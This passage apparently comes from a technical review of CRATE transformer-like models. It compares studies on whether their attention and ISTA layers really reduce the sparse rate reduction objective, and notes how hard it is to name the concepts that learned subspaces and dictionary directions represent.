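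Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, argue that the attention step doesn't compress even before training, because the layer keeps only the second of the two terms in the approximate gradient of Rᶜ. Suppose there is one token, its projection onto a subspace is 0.5, and all constants are 1. The exact gradient is 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4, so a full step down the gradient shrinks the projection to 0.1. The approximate gradient is 0.5 − 0.5³, but the layer keeps only −0.5³ = −0.125, so the same step increases the projection to 0.625.

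They confirmed this by running 12 attention steps on random data, without the ISTA steps. Rᶜ rose at every step when measured against the same subspaces before and after. Yu and colleagues' derivation keeps the missing part as a slight shrinking of Z, but the layer they define adds the attention output to the unshrunk Z. Bai and Ma, however, describe the shrinking as part of the calculation in practice, so the objection may not apply equally to every version.

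Yu and colleagues respond to such doubts with measurements from trained networks. They passed 1,000 ImageNet images through CRATE-Small and recorded Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of non-zero entries after each ISTA step. Both usually fell from layer to layer, but the share of non-zero entries rose at the last layer. They attribute this rise to the classifier that follows it. Untrained networks reduced the two measures less effectively, and models with more layers reduced them more effectively. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the claim that every layer reduces both measures.

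Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect of training. They combined all three terms of the objective into one measure and tracked it in small CRATE models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In untrained models, the objective improved over the first nine layers and then worsened. As training went on, it became worse at almost every layer. They suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and that training restores information the task needs. The two studies used different images, model sizes and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Bai and Ma's results with language models give some support to Hu and colleagues' finding. Early in training, later layers had fewer active entries, as intended, but this trend faded with more training.

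A fall in Rᶜ across layers is also weak evidence that the attention step works as derived. Each layer has its own subspaces, so Rᶜ can fall because the subspaces changed and not because the tokens moved. Hu and colleagues trained a version with the sign of the attention step reversed. Before training, its layers improved the overall objective much as the original's did, so the ISTA steps may account for much of the compression. Measuring Rᶜ before and after each attention step of a trained network, with the subspaces held fixed, would be more informative. Hu and colleagues made this kind of measurement with random subspaces.

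The objective may be useful even if the layers don't follow it. Hu and colleagues found that it was a better predictor than several standard measures of how well CRATE models generalise to new images. Adding the objective to the training loss improved accuracy on both CIFAR datasets.

### A purpose without a name

Even if every layer worked exactly as derived, the concepts it uses would still be unknown. In the derivation, head k compresses tokens towards subspace k, but training determines what that subspace represents. In the 12-layer language model, each head's subspace has 64 dimensions, so it can represent many concepts.

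The dictionary directions are closer to single concepts, but a person or a language model still has to name them from examples. Bai and Ma show a neuron in the three-layer CRATE that a language model described as responding to the regulation of gene expression, carbohydrate metabolism and cancer. In nearly all of its strongest examples, the neuron responds to "overexpression" or "overexpressed". The description scored 44, far above the average, even though it is much broader than the pattern in the text.

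CRATE therefore builds in sparsity and a division into subspaces, and it learns its concepts from scratch. Its dictionaries may vary with the random seed, as SAE dictionaries do, but none of these studies tests this.
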